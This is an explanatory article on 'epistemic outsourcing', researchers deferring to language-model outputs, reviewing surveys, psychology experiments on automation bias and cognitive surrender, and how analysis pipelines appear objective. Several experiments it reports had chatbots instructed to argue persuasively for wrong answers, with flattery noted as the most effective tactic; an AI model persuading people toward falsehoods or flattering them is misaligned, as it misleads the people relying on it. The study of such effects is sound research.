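# Epistemic outsourcing: how researchers come to defer to language models, and how interpretive scholars try to prevent it

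## What epistemic outsourcing means and where the term comes from

Epistemic outsourcing is the risk that researchers replace their own judgement with a language model's output, because they take its fluent answers as authoritative and the software around it as objective. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to predict words, and can then answer questions or turn documents into labels and numbers. The risk matters most in interpretive scholarship, which studies what texts, actions or concepts mean in their context. This includes history, philosophy, literary study and much qualitative social science. A passage in an old letter may allow several defensible readings, and there is usually no answer key for checking the model's reading.

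The term in this sense comes from Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), three scholars at the Technische Universität Berlin. In their preprint, *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, they surveyed what language models could do for historians, philosophers and sociologists of science. They concluded that these researchers need "LLM literacy", meaning they understand how a model processes language and arrives at an answer well enough to read that answer critically. Researchers without it risk epistemic outsourcing, which the preprint defines as "treating fluent outputs as authoritative and technical pipelines as inherently objective". A pipeline is the chain of steps from raw sources to a reported result, including the model, its instructions and the surrounding software.

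The definition combines trust in fluent prose with trust in technical procedure, and a researcher can easily have one without the other. Readers who trust fluent prose take a smooth, well-organised and confidently worded answer as a sign that somebody competent has weighed the sources. A scholar who would never quote a chatbot may still trust technical procedure and believe the bar chart a pipeline produces, because the software treated every document alike and seems to have left no room for anyone's opinion.

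Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich published a revised version under the same title in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* in March 2026. They kept the term but dropped the definition. In the passage on literacy, they now warn only that the risk exists. In the conclusion, they add that when scholars use models badly, epistemic outsourcing can smooth away whatever is ambiguous in the sources or specific to their time, and "fluent outputs and opaque pipelines" conceal the loss.

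The preprint describes a mistake by the researcher, who gives a model's output more authority than it has earned. The published conclusion describes the effect on the findings, where a word with two live meanings is reported with only one, or a phrase peculiar to the 1830s is given its present-day sense. Either can happen without the other, since a credulous researcher may still get an accurate reading, and a careful one may pass on a flattened reading without noticing. The earlier wording makes the better definition because it describes behavior that an observer could in principle detect. The later wording is best read as a description of the usual result. Neither version measures how often any of this happens; the paper is a survey of methods and presents the risk as a warning.

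### Ten thousand letters

An invented example helps distinguish the two kinds of trust. A historian has 10,000 letters by naturalists, half from the early nineteenth century and half from the late nineteenth century, and wants to know whether the writers became less willing to express doubt. There are too many letters to read closely for a single article, so the historian asks a model.

The historian can give a chatbot access to the letters and ask it the question directly. A minute later the historian has an essay, with quotations, whose conclusion is that naturalists grew more confident as their science became a profession. Alternatively, the historian can build a pipeline that splits the letters into passages and has the model label each one "doubt" or "no doubt". Researchers call this labelling annotation or, in qualitative work, coding. The historian then compares the percentage of passages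 labelled "doubt" in each half of the century.

Suppose a young naturalist writes to a famous older one, "I venture, with great diffidence, to suggest that the two species are one." The writer may be expressing doubt, or may be certain and just being polite. If manners became plainer over the century, the label "doubt" would become rarer even though nobody's confidence had changed. The essay might mention this briefly or leave it out, and the percentages don't show it.

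### What the model does with the letters

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer of the model then adjusts every token's numbers according to the other tokens in the text, so "doubt" ends up with different numbers in "I doubt it" than in "no doubt". This approach builds on the linguist Zellig Harris's 1954 proposal that words that differ in meaning also differ in where they occur. Simons and colleagues note that the success of language models supports the modest form of this idea, that meaning and patterns of use are correlated. Philosophers and linguists still dispute the stronger claim that patterns of use are part of what meaning is.

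Generative models, which write text, learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. To produce an essay, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This training most directly produces smooth, coherent prose. That prose may still be unfaithful to a letter from 1831, especially because most of the training text is recent and the letter's vocabulary is older.

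Other models represent text instead of writing it. Full-context models, the best known of which is BERT, learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They turn a word or passage into numbers, which researchers use to classify passages or measure how close two passages are. What counts as close depends on the model's training. Developers trained SPECTER, for example, to place scientific papers near each other if a citation links them, so its distances partly reflect the habits and loyalties that govern whom scientists cite.

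The numbers may not capture the distinction a historian cares about, and results so far are mixed. Simons and colleagues describe an attempt to sort uses of the word "theory" in nearly 4,000 digital humanities articles by meaning, but the resulting groups mostly reflected grammar. In a similar exercise by Simons, on about 4,000 hand-labelled occurrences of "Planck", the groups matched the expected senses reasonably well. But "Planck" is a single word and a proper name. Doubt in naturalists' letters would surely be harder to sort, because it has no fixed vocabulary.

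A historian directs a generative model with a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language that may include a few labelled examples. No programming is necessary. The prompt, the choice of model, its settings and the rule that turns answers into labels make up the study's configuration. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages that seem relevant, often by comparing embeddings, and the model writes an answer from them. The historian can then check the answer against real letters, which is a great improvement over an answer without sources. However, the answer may rest on only thirty letters out of 10,000, chosen by a ranking method the historian has never seen.

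### Easier tools, the same need for knowledge

A chatbot is much easier to start using than BERT, and Simons and colleagues think this is part of the danger. They call the problem the accessibility–literacy trade-off. In the preprint, they described it as a fairly ordinary choice between convenience and control. In the published version, they argue more sharply that generative models lower the barrier to entry without lowering the literacy researchers need to interpret the results responsibly. Full-context models such as BERT require technical set-up, computing power and decisions about training and evaluation, but they tend to leave intermediate products that a researcher can inspect, such as groupings of passages or the threshold at which a score becomes a label. In a chatbot, many of the same decisions are hidden in default settings.

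"Trade-off" is a slightly misleading name for this, because researchers need the literacy with either tool. The easier tool removes the occasion for acquiring it. A historian who wanted BERT to detect doubt would first have had to label hundreds of passages by hand, and would soon have come across the diffident young naturalist. A historian using a chatbot can get a result without deciding what counts as doubt.

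Two things complicate the argument. Literacy does not fully protect researchers, since, as the paper concedes, a complicated pipeline can hide important choices even from people with technical skill. The line between the easy tool and the inspectable one has also blurred. Many chatbots can now write and run code, so the historian can ask one to build the entire pipeline and receive percentages that look like the product of careful technical work without having made any of the choices behind them. Both kinds of trust then operate at once, because the chatbot's fluent prose makes the procedure seem reliable. The paper recommends treating exploratory outputs as proposals and testing any output that is to support a claim against independent evidence.

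### What the term does not cover

Hallucination is the usual name for fluent text that a model has made up, such as a quotation from a letter that does not exist. It is a defect in the output, whereas epistemic outsourcing is something researchers do, and either can occur without the other. If a historian looks up the quotation and fails to find it, the model has hallucinated but the historian has not outsourced any judgement. Accepting the essay on naturalists' confidence because it reads well is outsourcing, even if every quotation in it is genuine. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about a related coinage, "epistemia", which it refuses to reduce to occasional hallucination or to naive users. It warns that the work of evaluation shifts to the user while becoming easier to skip. More accurate models would therefore produce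 fewer false quotations without necessarily making researchers less likely to outsource their judgement.

Cognitive offloading is broader than epistemic outsourcing and mostly harmless. People offload when they write a shopping list or use a calculator, and a historian does it by keeping letters in a database. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) draws the boundary between the two at judging which sources have authority. A search engine returns a list of competing sources, and the user has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot can search, filter, combine and explain in one answer, and a user who treats it as an oracle hands over that decision along with the work of searching. This boundary is in the right place, although the contrast is a little overstated, since plenty of people never looked past the top search result.

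Scholars also routinely rely on each other. A historian may accept an archivist's dating of an undated letter without checking the watermark. In *Is there a problem with cognitive outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) uses "cognitive outsourcing" to mean letting other people collect and process information, and asks whether this is wrong in itself. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) is closer to the Berlin usage and discusses people who outsource reflective knowledge to models. Epistemic outsourcing differs from ordinary reliance in the grounds for trust. The historian has reason to believe the archivist, who is trained, has dated letters correctly before, and can explain the dating if asked. Good prose is not a reason of this kind, and neither is the mere fact that a computer did the counting. If somebody had tested the model on comparable letters and found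 it reliable, depending on it might be as justified as depending on the archivist.

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that even researchers who hand epistemic work to AI enhancements of their own minds remain as responsible as before for mistakes in what they report, though the designers of the technology may sometimes share the blame.

Mark Carrigan, in *The pedagogical risks of generative AI*, objects to the related phrase "cognitive outsourcing" because it assumes that the technology stops people from developing their abilities, so whoever uses the phrase has no need to look at what people did with the technology. Carrigan is writing about students, and argues that the phrase hides differences in how they use chatbots. One student asks a chatbot to attack a proposition and gets better at defending it, a skill that remains when the chatbot is gone. Another has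 the chatbot structure an essay, and may never learn to structure one. Carrigan prefers "cognitive dependence", which can be acceptable or unacceptable, and would ask whether the tool supports a person's thinking or substitutes for it, which abilities it opens up or closes off, and whether the person can count on having access to it later. Carrigan also grants that the risk is real, and that "cognitive outsourcing" is too widely understood to give up.

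Only part of this applies to researchers. Carrigan is concerned with abilities that a student may fail to develop, while the Berlin paper is concerned with the support for a claim at present. A historian with thirty years' experience can outsource a judgement by not exercising it, and be no less able the following week. But the complaint about verdicts does apply to researchers. Use of a model is not evidence of epistemic outsourcing. Anyone making the charge must show that the researcher gave the output more authority than was justified, and this is rarely clear from a published article. Better evidence comes from what the researcher checked, what they changed, and whether they accepted answers that their own checking would have rejected, which is called over-reliance.

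### How many researchers use language models

Researchers' use of language models was already common two years ago. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 published authors for *LLMs as Research Tools* and found that 81% had used language models somewhere in their research, most often to look for information or edit text and least often to analyse or generate data. A 2025 survey of more than 2,400 researchers by the publisher Wiley found that 84% used AI tools, up from 57% the year before, and 62% used them specifically for research and publication tasks, up from 45% (Research Information, *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"*). In Russia, a Higher School of Economics survey of about 1,200 scientists found that 85% used AI tools, and nearly all of those used generative services (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). Google's *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and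 colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 600 or so scientists surveyed used some form of AI every day.

Humanities scholars use AI tools less than other researchers. Oxford University Press asked 2,201 researchers in 2026 how often they used AI tools in their research, and Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) gives the answers by discipline. In the arts and humanities, 18% used them frequently and 35% never did, compared with 36% and 18% in the social sciences. The natural sciences and medicine were similar to the social sciences. So the fields with most reason to worry about epistemic outsourcing use the tools least, although nearly two thirds of their respondents use them at least rarely. The survey defined AI tools loosely, including translation software and plagiarism checkers.

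Published articles show much less use of language models. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that only 17% of biology preprints acknowledged language models. Some of the gap must come from authors who don't disclose their use. Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reported from the Oxford survey that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. Some of them may not know the rules. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, reports that 74% of researchers are unsure when to disclose. In the Oxford survey, 40% of recent authors also said that the journal had not asked. Readers often cannot tell from an article whether a model was used in getting from the sources to the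 claim.

These figures don't show what researchers do with an answer once they have it. The closest evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. The other two thirds are not necessarily epistemic outsourcing, because many requests need no follow-up and a scientist can check an answer in the library or the laboratory, where OpenAI has no record of it. The sample covers seven fields, from biology to physics, none of them interpretive.

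## How fluent answers come to be trusted

Chat records can't show why people accept answers without checking them, but psychological experiments together suggest a sequence of steps. The historian with 10,000 letters asks a chatbot whether naturalists became less willing to express doubt, and gets a clear, confident essay. Because the essay is easy to read, the historian assumes it is competent work. The question now feels settled, so the historian looks no further and also becomes more confident in their own understanding of the subject. No single experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

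### Processing fluency and automation bias

Processing fluency is how easy a person finds it to take in information, and smooth prose usually produces it. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) lists five things people consider when they judge whether a claim is true: whether it fits what else they know, whether it is consistent and plausible, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. People can assess each of these by examining the details, which takes effort, or by noticing how easily they process the claim. According to Schwarz, ease makes them more likely to accept the claim, whichever of the five they are assessing.

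Trusting fluent writing used to have some merit as a shortcut in scholarship, because a person usually had to know something about Victorian naturalists to write a clear, well-organised page about them. A language model can write that page whether or not the claims in it are true.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, which discusses language models for infectious-disease doctors, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. An annotator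 who keeps a label only because the software suggested it makes the same kind of error.

A chatbot can prompt both responses because it is a machine and it writes well. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people keep reasoning with the tool's help, because people who surrender don't construct their own answer.

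Shaw and Nave looked for this behaviour in three experiments with 1,372 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Everybody answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Randomly assigned hidden instructions made it give either the right answer to a problem or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way.

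The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right, while those with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was not. People with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They reported 77% confidence, compared with 65.3% for people without it, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

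The figure of 79.8% somewhat overstates the surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and unaided participants got more than half of the problems wrong. Many of those who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer would therefore have reached it alone, and may have taken the reply as confirmation. Shaw and Nave could not observe participants' thinking, so they inferred surrender from the answers people gave. The loss of 14 percentage points is better evidence because they assigned access to the chatbot at random. That loss is an average over all the problems, including the many on which people never opened the chat.

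In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot, but the difference in accuracy between good and bad advice stayed about the same. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would make participants more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. Bad advice was still worse for them than none, since they got 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong and 64.2% right when they had to solve a problem without it.

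### Trust without feedback

Because Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, their third experiment can't show which of the two helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on its own. Students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false. In the third of four experiments, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all of a student's first four conversations, or for the wrong one in all four. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had got right with the most confidence.

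Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time to a chatbot with a perfect record, and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Four wrong answers in a row had not made these students any warier of the chatbot. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow with good experience.

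As Jones and colleagues point out, such evidence may never come for historical questions that nobody decisively resolves. This is normal in interpretive scholarship. A historian who accepts a wrong reading of the diffident young naturalist will not be shown the correct one afterwards.

The same experiment roughly tests how much the prose matters. Students who saw only a line giving the AI's answer, without any argument, gave in 17% of the time, while those who had a conversation with the AI gave in 42% of the time. But smooth prose may account for only part of the difference, because a conversation also contains reasons and replies to objections, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

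### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Scholars often should withhold an answer, since "the letters do not settle this" is a respectable finding. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people withheld answers, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any question. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

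In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and people declined 1% of the questions instead of 35%. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, where access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up a right answer, or stopped looking for one, because a wrong one was available.

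Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers stated these terms only once, at the start, these participants did not decline significantly more questions than those with no money at stake. The next experiment repeated the terms with every question, and the share of questions declined rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. With money at stake, participants who had access to AI also consulted it less often and got more answers right. Paying for accuracy can therefore restore some of people's own judgement, but these stakes restored only a small part of their willingness to admit ignorance.

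Participants had some reason to trust the AI, even though its advice was usually wrong. They didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail, and someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust another one. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that deferring to the advice cannot count as sensible delegation. But the experiments do show that people have a lower threshold for deciding they know enough when an answer is available. The reason is less clear. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, people may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit once an answer is in front of them, or fluent prose may suppress the doubt that would have made them pause. They also didn't test whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much.

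### How confidence passes to the reader

Advice from a language model can also make people more confident in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the second of two experiments, they randomly chose who received a plan written by GPT-4, and receiving one raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from every GPT-4 plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

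*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews similar findings. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, AI raised people's scores on law-school admission problems by about three points, but people still overestimated their scores by about four points. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and that this effect persisted after the AI was gone. Koch argues that people judge their ability by the finished output, which the model has improved, instead of by what they understand. If this is right, their overconfidence is closely related to the illusions of understanding that critics of AI in science worry about.

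Self-confidence can also protect people. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch cites, those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, whereas those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating its output more actively. A historian whose confidence comes from years of reading letters may be more inclined to question the chatbot's essay than one whose confidence comes from the essay itself.

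### Why explanations can support right and wrong answers alike

Asking a model to explain its answer is an imperfect remedy, because the model can also write a good argument for a wrong answer, and a reader who cannot check the answer can judge only whether the argument sounds right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to reproduce this situation by giving high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve, together with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. Besides the answer, some saw an argument for it, some saw arguments for and against it, and others saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) or a summary of the trace.

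| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures weakly support this for one-sided arguments but not for traces, which left the acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The researchers also say that only the format with arguments for and against helped people with both right and wrong answers, but summaries did so too, by less. "False trust", their measure of the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%) and lowest when they saw arguments for and against (40.9%). With only 25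 people per format, each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so most of these differences could be chance. Arguments on both sides are promising but need a larger trial.

Participants most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They least often found the reasoning trace helpful, even though it was the only text the first model had produced while working toward the answer. An explanation can apparently satisfy readers without showing where the answer came from.

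Other studies support the general claim better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

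Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones, though presumably this holds only if the sources are reliable and the links work. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This fits Schwarz's account, since a contradiction interrupts easy reading and may send the reader back to the details. Sources are more dependable for a historian, who can open the letter and check whether the young naturalist was expressing doubt or being polite. Contradictions may become less useful as models improve, because readers will see fewer of them to alert them to the remaining errors.

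### People who reject AI judgements

Not everybody defers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without one. Deference isn't the usual response to advice in general, either. According to earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when they would do better to move halfway.

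Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people resisted an AI's verdicts, especially when it judged something to be a lie. They asked 373 people to decide whether personal stories, such as an account of a car accident, were true. Each story came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious AI lie detector. When the detector judged a story to be a lie, people moved the verdict about 19 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale. When it judged a story to be true, they moved the verdict only about 5 points towards "lie". The higher the detector's confidence that a story was a lie, the further people departed from its verdict. These adjustments made their judgements worse. On a measure of telling lies from truths, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a detector that was right 89% of the time scored 0.90,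 and the people it advised scored 0.76.

This result is partly arithmetic, because a verdict at the end of the scale leaves more room to move away from it. The detector also gave its verdict as a position on a slider, without any prose that might have persuaded people. Still, the experiment shows that expressed confidence is not enough to produce deference. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and dislike calling somebody a liar. Many scholars probably feel as sure of their ability to read a letter, and some will reject a model's good readings for the same reason.

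### From short puzzles to scholarship

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers working on short puzzles with one right answer, but some studies have tested doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without it.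 It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

Other studies of doctors point the other way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts a randomised experiment with written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Some of those physicians presumably did not follow good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. They could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although a chatbot could influence a diagnosis without the notes showing it.

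There seems to be no comparable experiment with historians, philosophers or literary scholars, so any estimate for them is a judgement. The models' age matters little, because in most of these experiments the researchers arranged for the wrong answers. Unlike the participants, scholars can spend weeks on a question and consult a library, and they have a reputation to lose if they get it wrong. Knowledge also helps. In the students' first conversations, on questions they felt sure about, the chatbot persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Scholars in their own field are therefore likely to accept a smaller share of wrong answers than the participants did.

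But researchers tend to use language models on material they have only partly read. The historian may know a lot about Victorian manners and still have read only a few hundred of the 10,000 letters. That is enough to catch a misreading in a letter the essay quotes. A claim about how the whole collection changed over a century is much harder to judge, and there the historian is in nearly the same position as the students who never learned the right answer.

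## How a chain of software steps comes to look objective

Instead of asking a chatbot for an essay about a collection, a historian can run the collection through a pipeline of software steps. The result is a bar chart rather than prose, and it might show that naturalists expressed doubt in 31% of passages in the early half of the collection and 19% in the late half. People trusted the results of fixed procedures long before language models existed, often with good reason.

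### Mechanical objectivity and trust in numbers

In their 2007 book *Objectivity*, the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe an ideal they call mechanical objectivity, in which scientists try to follow procedures that leave no room for their own judgement. Daston and Galison trace the ideal through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which scientists learn what a typical skeleton or snowflake looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers thought their job was to correct the imperfections of a specimen and show the ideal form. By the middle of the nineteenth century, many scientists regarded such corrections as a temptation to resist, and turned to cameras, tracing devices and strict rules.

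The British physicist Arthur Worthington had good reason to make the change. For almost twenty years he glimpsed the splashes of falling drops by the light of a spark and drew them as symmetrical. When he managed to photograph them in 1894, they were irregular. He had seen irregular splashes before but had dismissed them as accidents.

For Daston and Galison, "mechanical objectivity" describes how somebody produced a result, not how accurate it is, so a result produced without judgement can still be wrong. An untouched photograph could be a worse guide than a good drawing if it was blurred or showed an abnormal specimen. In the twentieth century, scientists found that they could not sort X-rays and brain-wave recordings by rules alone, and they came to rely on trained judgement again.

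Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) explains why such results persuade. Porter argues that experts turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams largely because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its projects. Victorian actuaries, whose position was more secure, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace their judgement. On this account, a historian has most reason to produce percentages when applying for funding from a panel of scientists, who may not accept thirty years of reading the letters as evidence.

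### Messeri and Crockett's four roles and three illusions

The leading account of how AI acquires this kind of authority is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. They read recent papers on how AI could improve research and sorted the hopes in them into four roles for AI. The last column applies each role to the letters.

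| Role | Stage of research | What enthusiasts hope AI will do | With the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Search and summarise more literature than anyone can read, and suggest hypotheses | A chatbot summarises what historians have written on scientific manners |
| Surrogate | Data collection | Generate data that are hard or expensive to get, including simulated participants | A model writes imitation letters for a decade from which few survive |
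| Quant | Data analysis | Label and model data too large or complex for people | The pipeline labels passages "doubt" or "no doubt" |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Judge the merit of papers and predict which findings will replicate | A journal's software assesses the finished article |

The Surrogate is a plausible role for AI in history. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, report that researchers already generate period-style sentences to train and test models where real sources are sparse. The roles also create demand for each other, since Surrogates produce datasets for Quants to analyse, and both lead to more papers for Arbiters to judge and Oracles to summarise. Enthusiasts expect AI in all four roles to make research more productive and less biased.

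Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust AI in these roles become prone to three illusions. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Suppose a model predicts with 97% accuracy which passages an expert would label "doubt". The historian may feel that they now understand how naturalists expressed doubt, when they have only learned that a model can find it. The second is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those they can test with AI. A pipeline can easily test whether doubt became rarer in letters, so the historian may never ask whether naturalists had begun to keep their doubts for conversation, which the pipeline can't test. The third is the illusion of objectivity, in which researchers believe that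 AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when its outputs reflect the standpoints of its developers and training data.

The illusions of breadth and objectivity accompany what Messeri and Crockett call monocultures, after farms that grow a single crop. If one kind of method or one standpoint crowds out the rest, science becomes more vulnerable to error, and fewer people can notice. In their account, the process starts with building a tool, which takes dozens or hundreds of judgements. Once the tool exists, "these choices disappear behind the objective sheen of a quantitative model", especially for people who did not build it.

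In experiments, people trusted AI more with tasks described as objective, and preferred explanations that were simple and quantitative. This may explain why a scholar who wouldn't trust a chatbot might trust a pipeline. Many scholars would hesitate to let a machine decide whether a young naturalist was unsure or merely polite, because that is plainly a matter of interpretation. Counting the passages labelled "doubt" sounds more objective, although every label depends on the same interpretation.

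The evidence is best for the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about it. The other two illusions were mostly predictions in 2024. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans have since partly tested the idea that AI narrows research, in a 2026 *Nature* article analysing 41.3 million natural-science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower. This supports the prediction of a monoculture, though the effect is small. The illusion also requires scientists to mistake the narrower range for the whole, which the study doesn't show.

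Messeri and Crockett doubt that better models will help, because the illusions come from how researchers trust them. Their argument is most convincing for the illusion of objectivity, because somebody would still have to choose the definition of doubt even if a model applied it perfectly.

### Who made the choices in the letters pipeline

The historian chose the collection, but families had already decided which letters to keep, and libraries had decided which to scan. Zichert and Simons point out that digitisation is uneven across regions, institutions and genres, and that early periods are often sparse. If most of the surviving early letters were from young men to eminent ones, and most of the later ones were between colleagues, the early letters will sound more diffident, whatever their writers believed.

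Software then transcribes the handwriting. If a naturalist wrote "certainly", crossed it out and put "probably", the change is good evidence of doubt, but many transcription programs would give only "probably" because their developers chose to leave out deletions. The historian could have looked for a program that keeps deletions, but would first have had to notice that they were missing.

Next, the software splits the letters into passages of 200 words, a default that the historian never changed. The young naturalist's apology may fall in one passage and his claim about the two species in the next. The model then labels the two separately, so the apology no longer refers to anything in particular and the claim seems perfectly confident.

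Most passages concern health, postage and dead birds, so the historian uses a search component to pick out those that make a scientific claim. It compares the embedding of the search phrase with that of each passage, usually by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The embedding model's developer determined what counts as similar by choosing the training data. A default in the search software sets how many passages go on to the next step. Tentative claims may resemble the search phrase less than bold ones do, in which case the search discards some expressions of doubt before the pipeline can count them.

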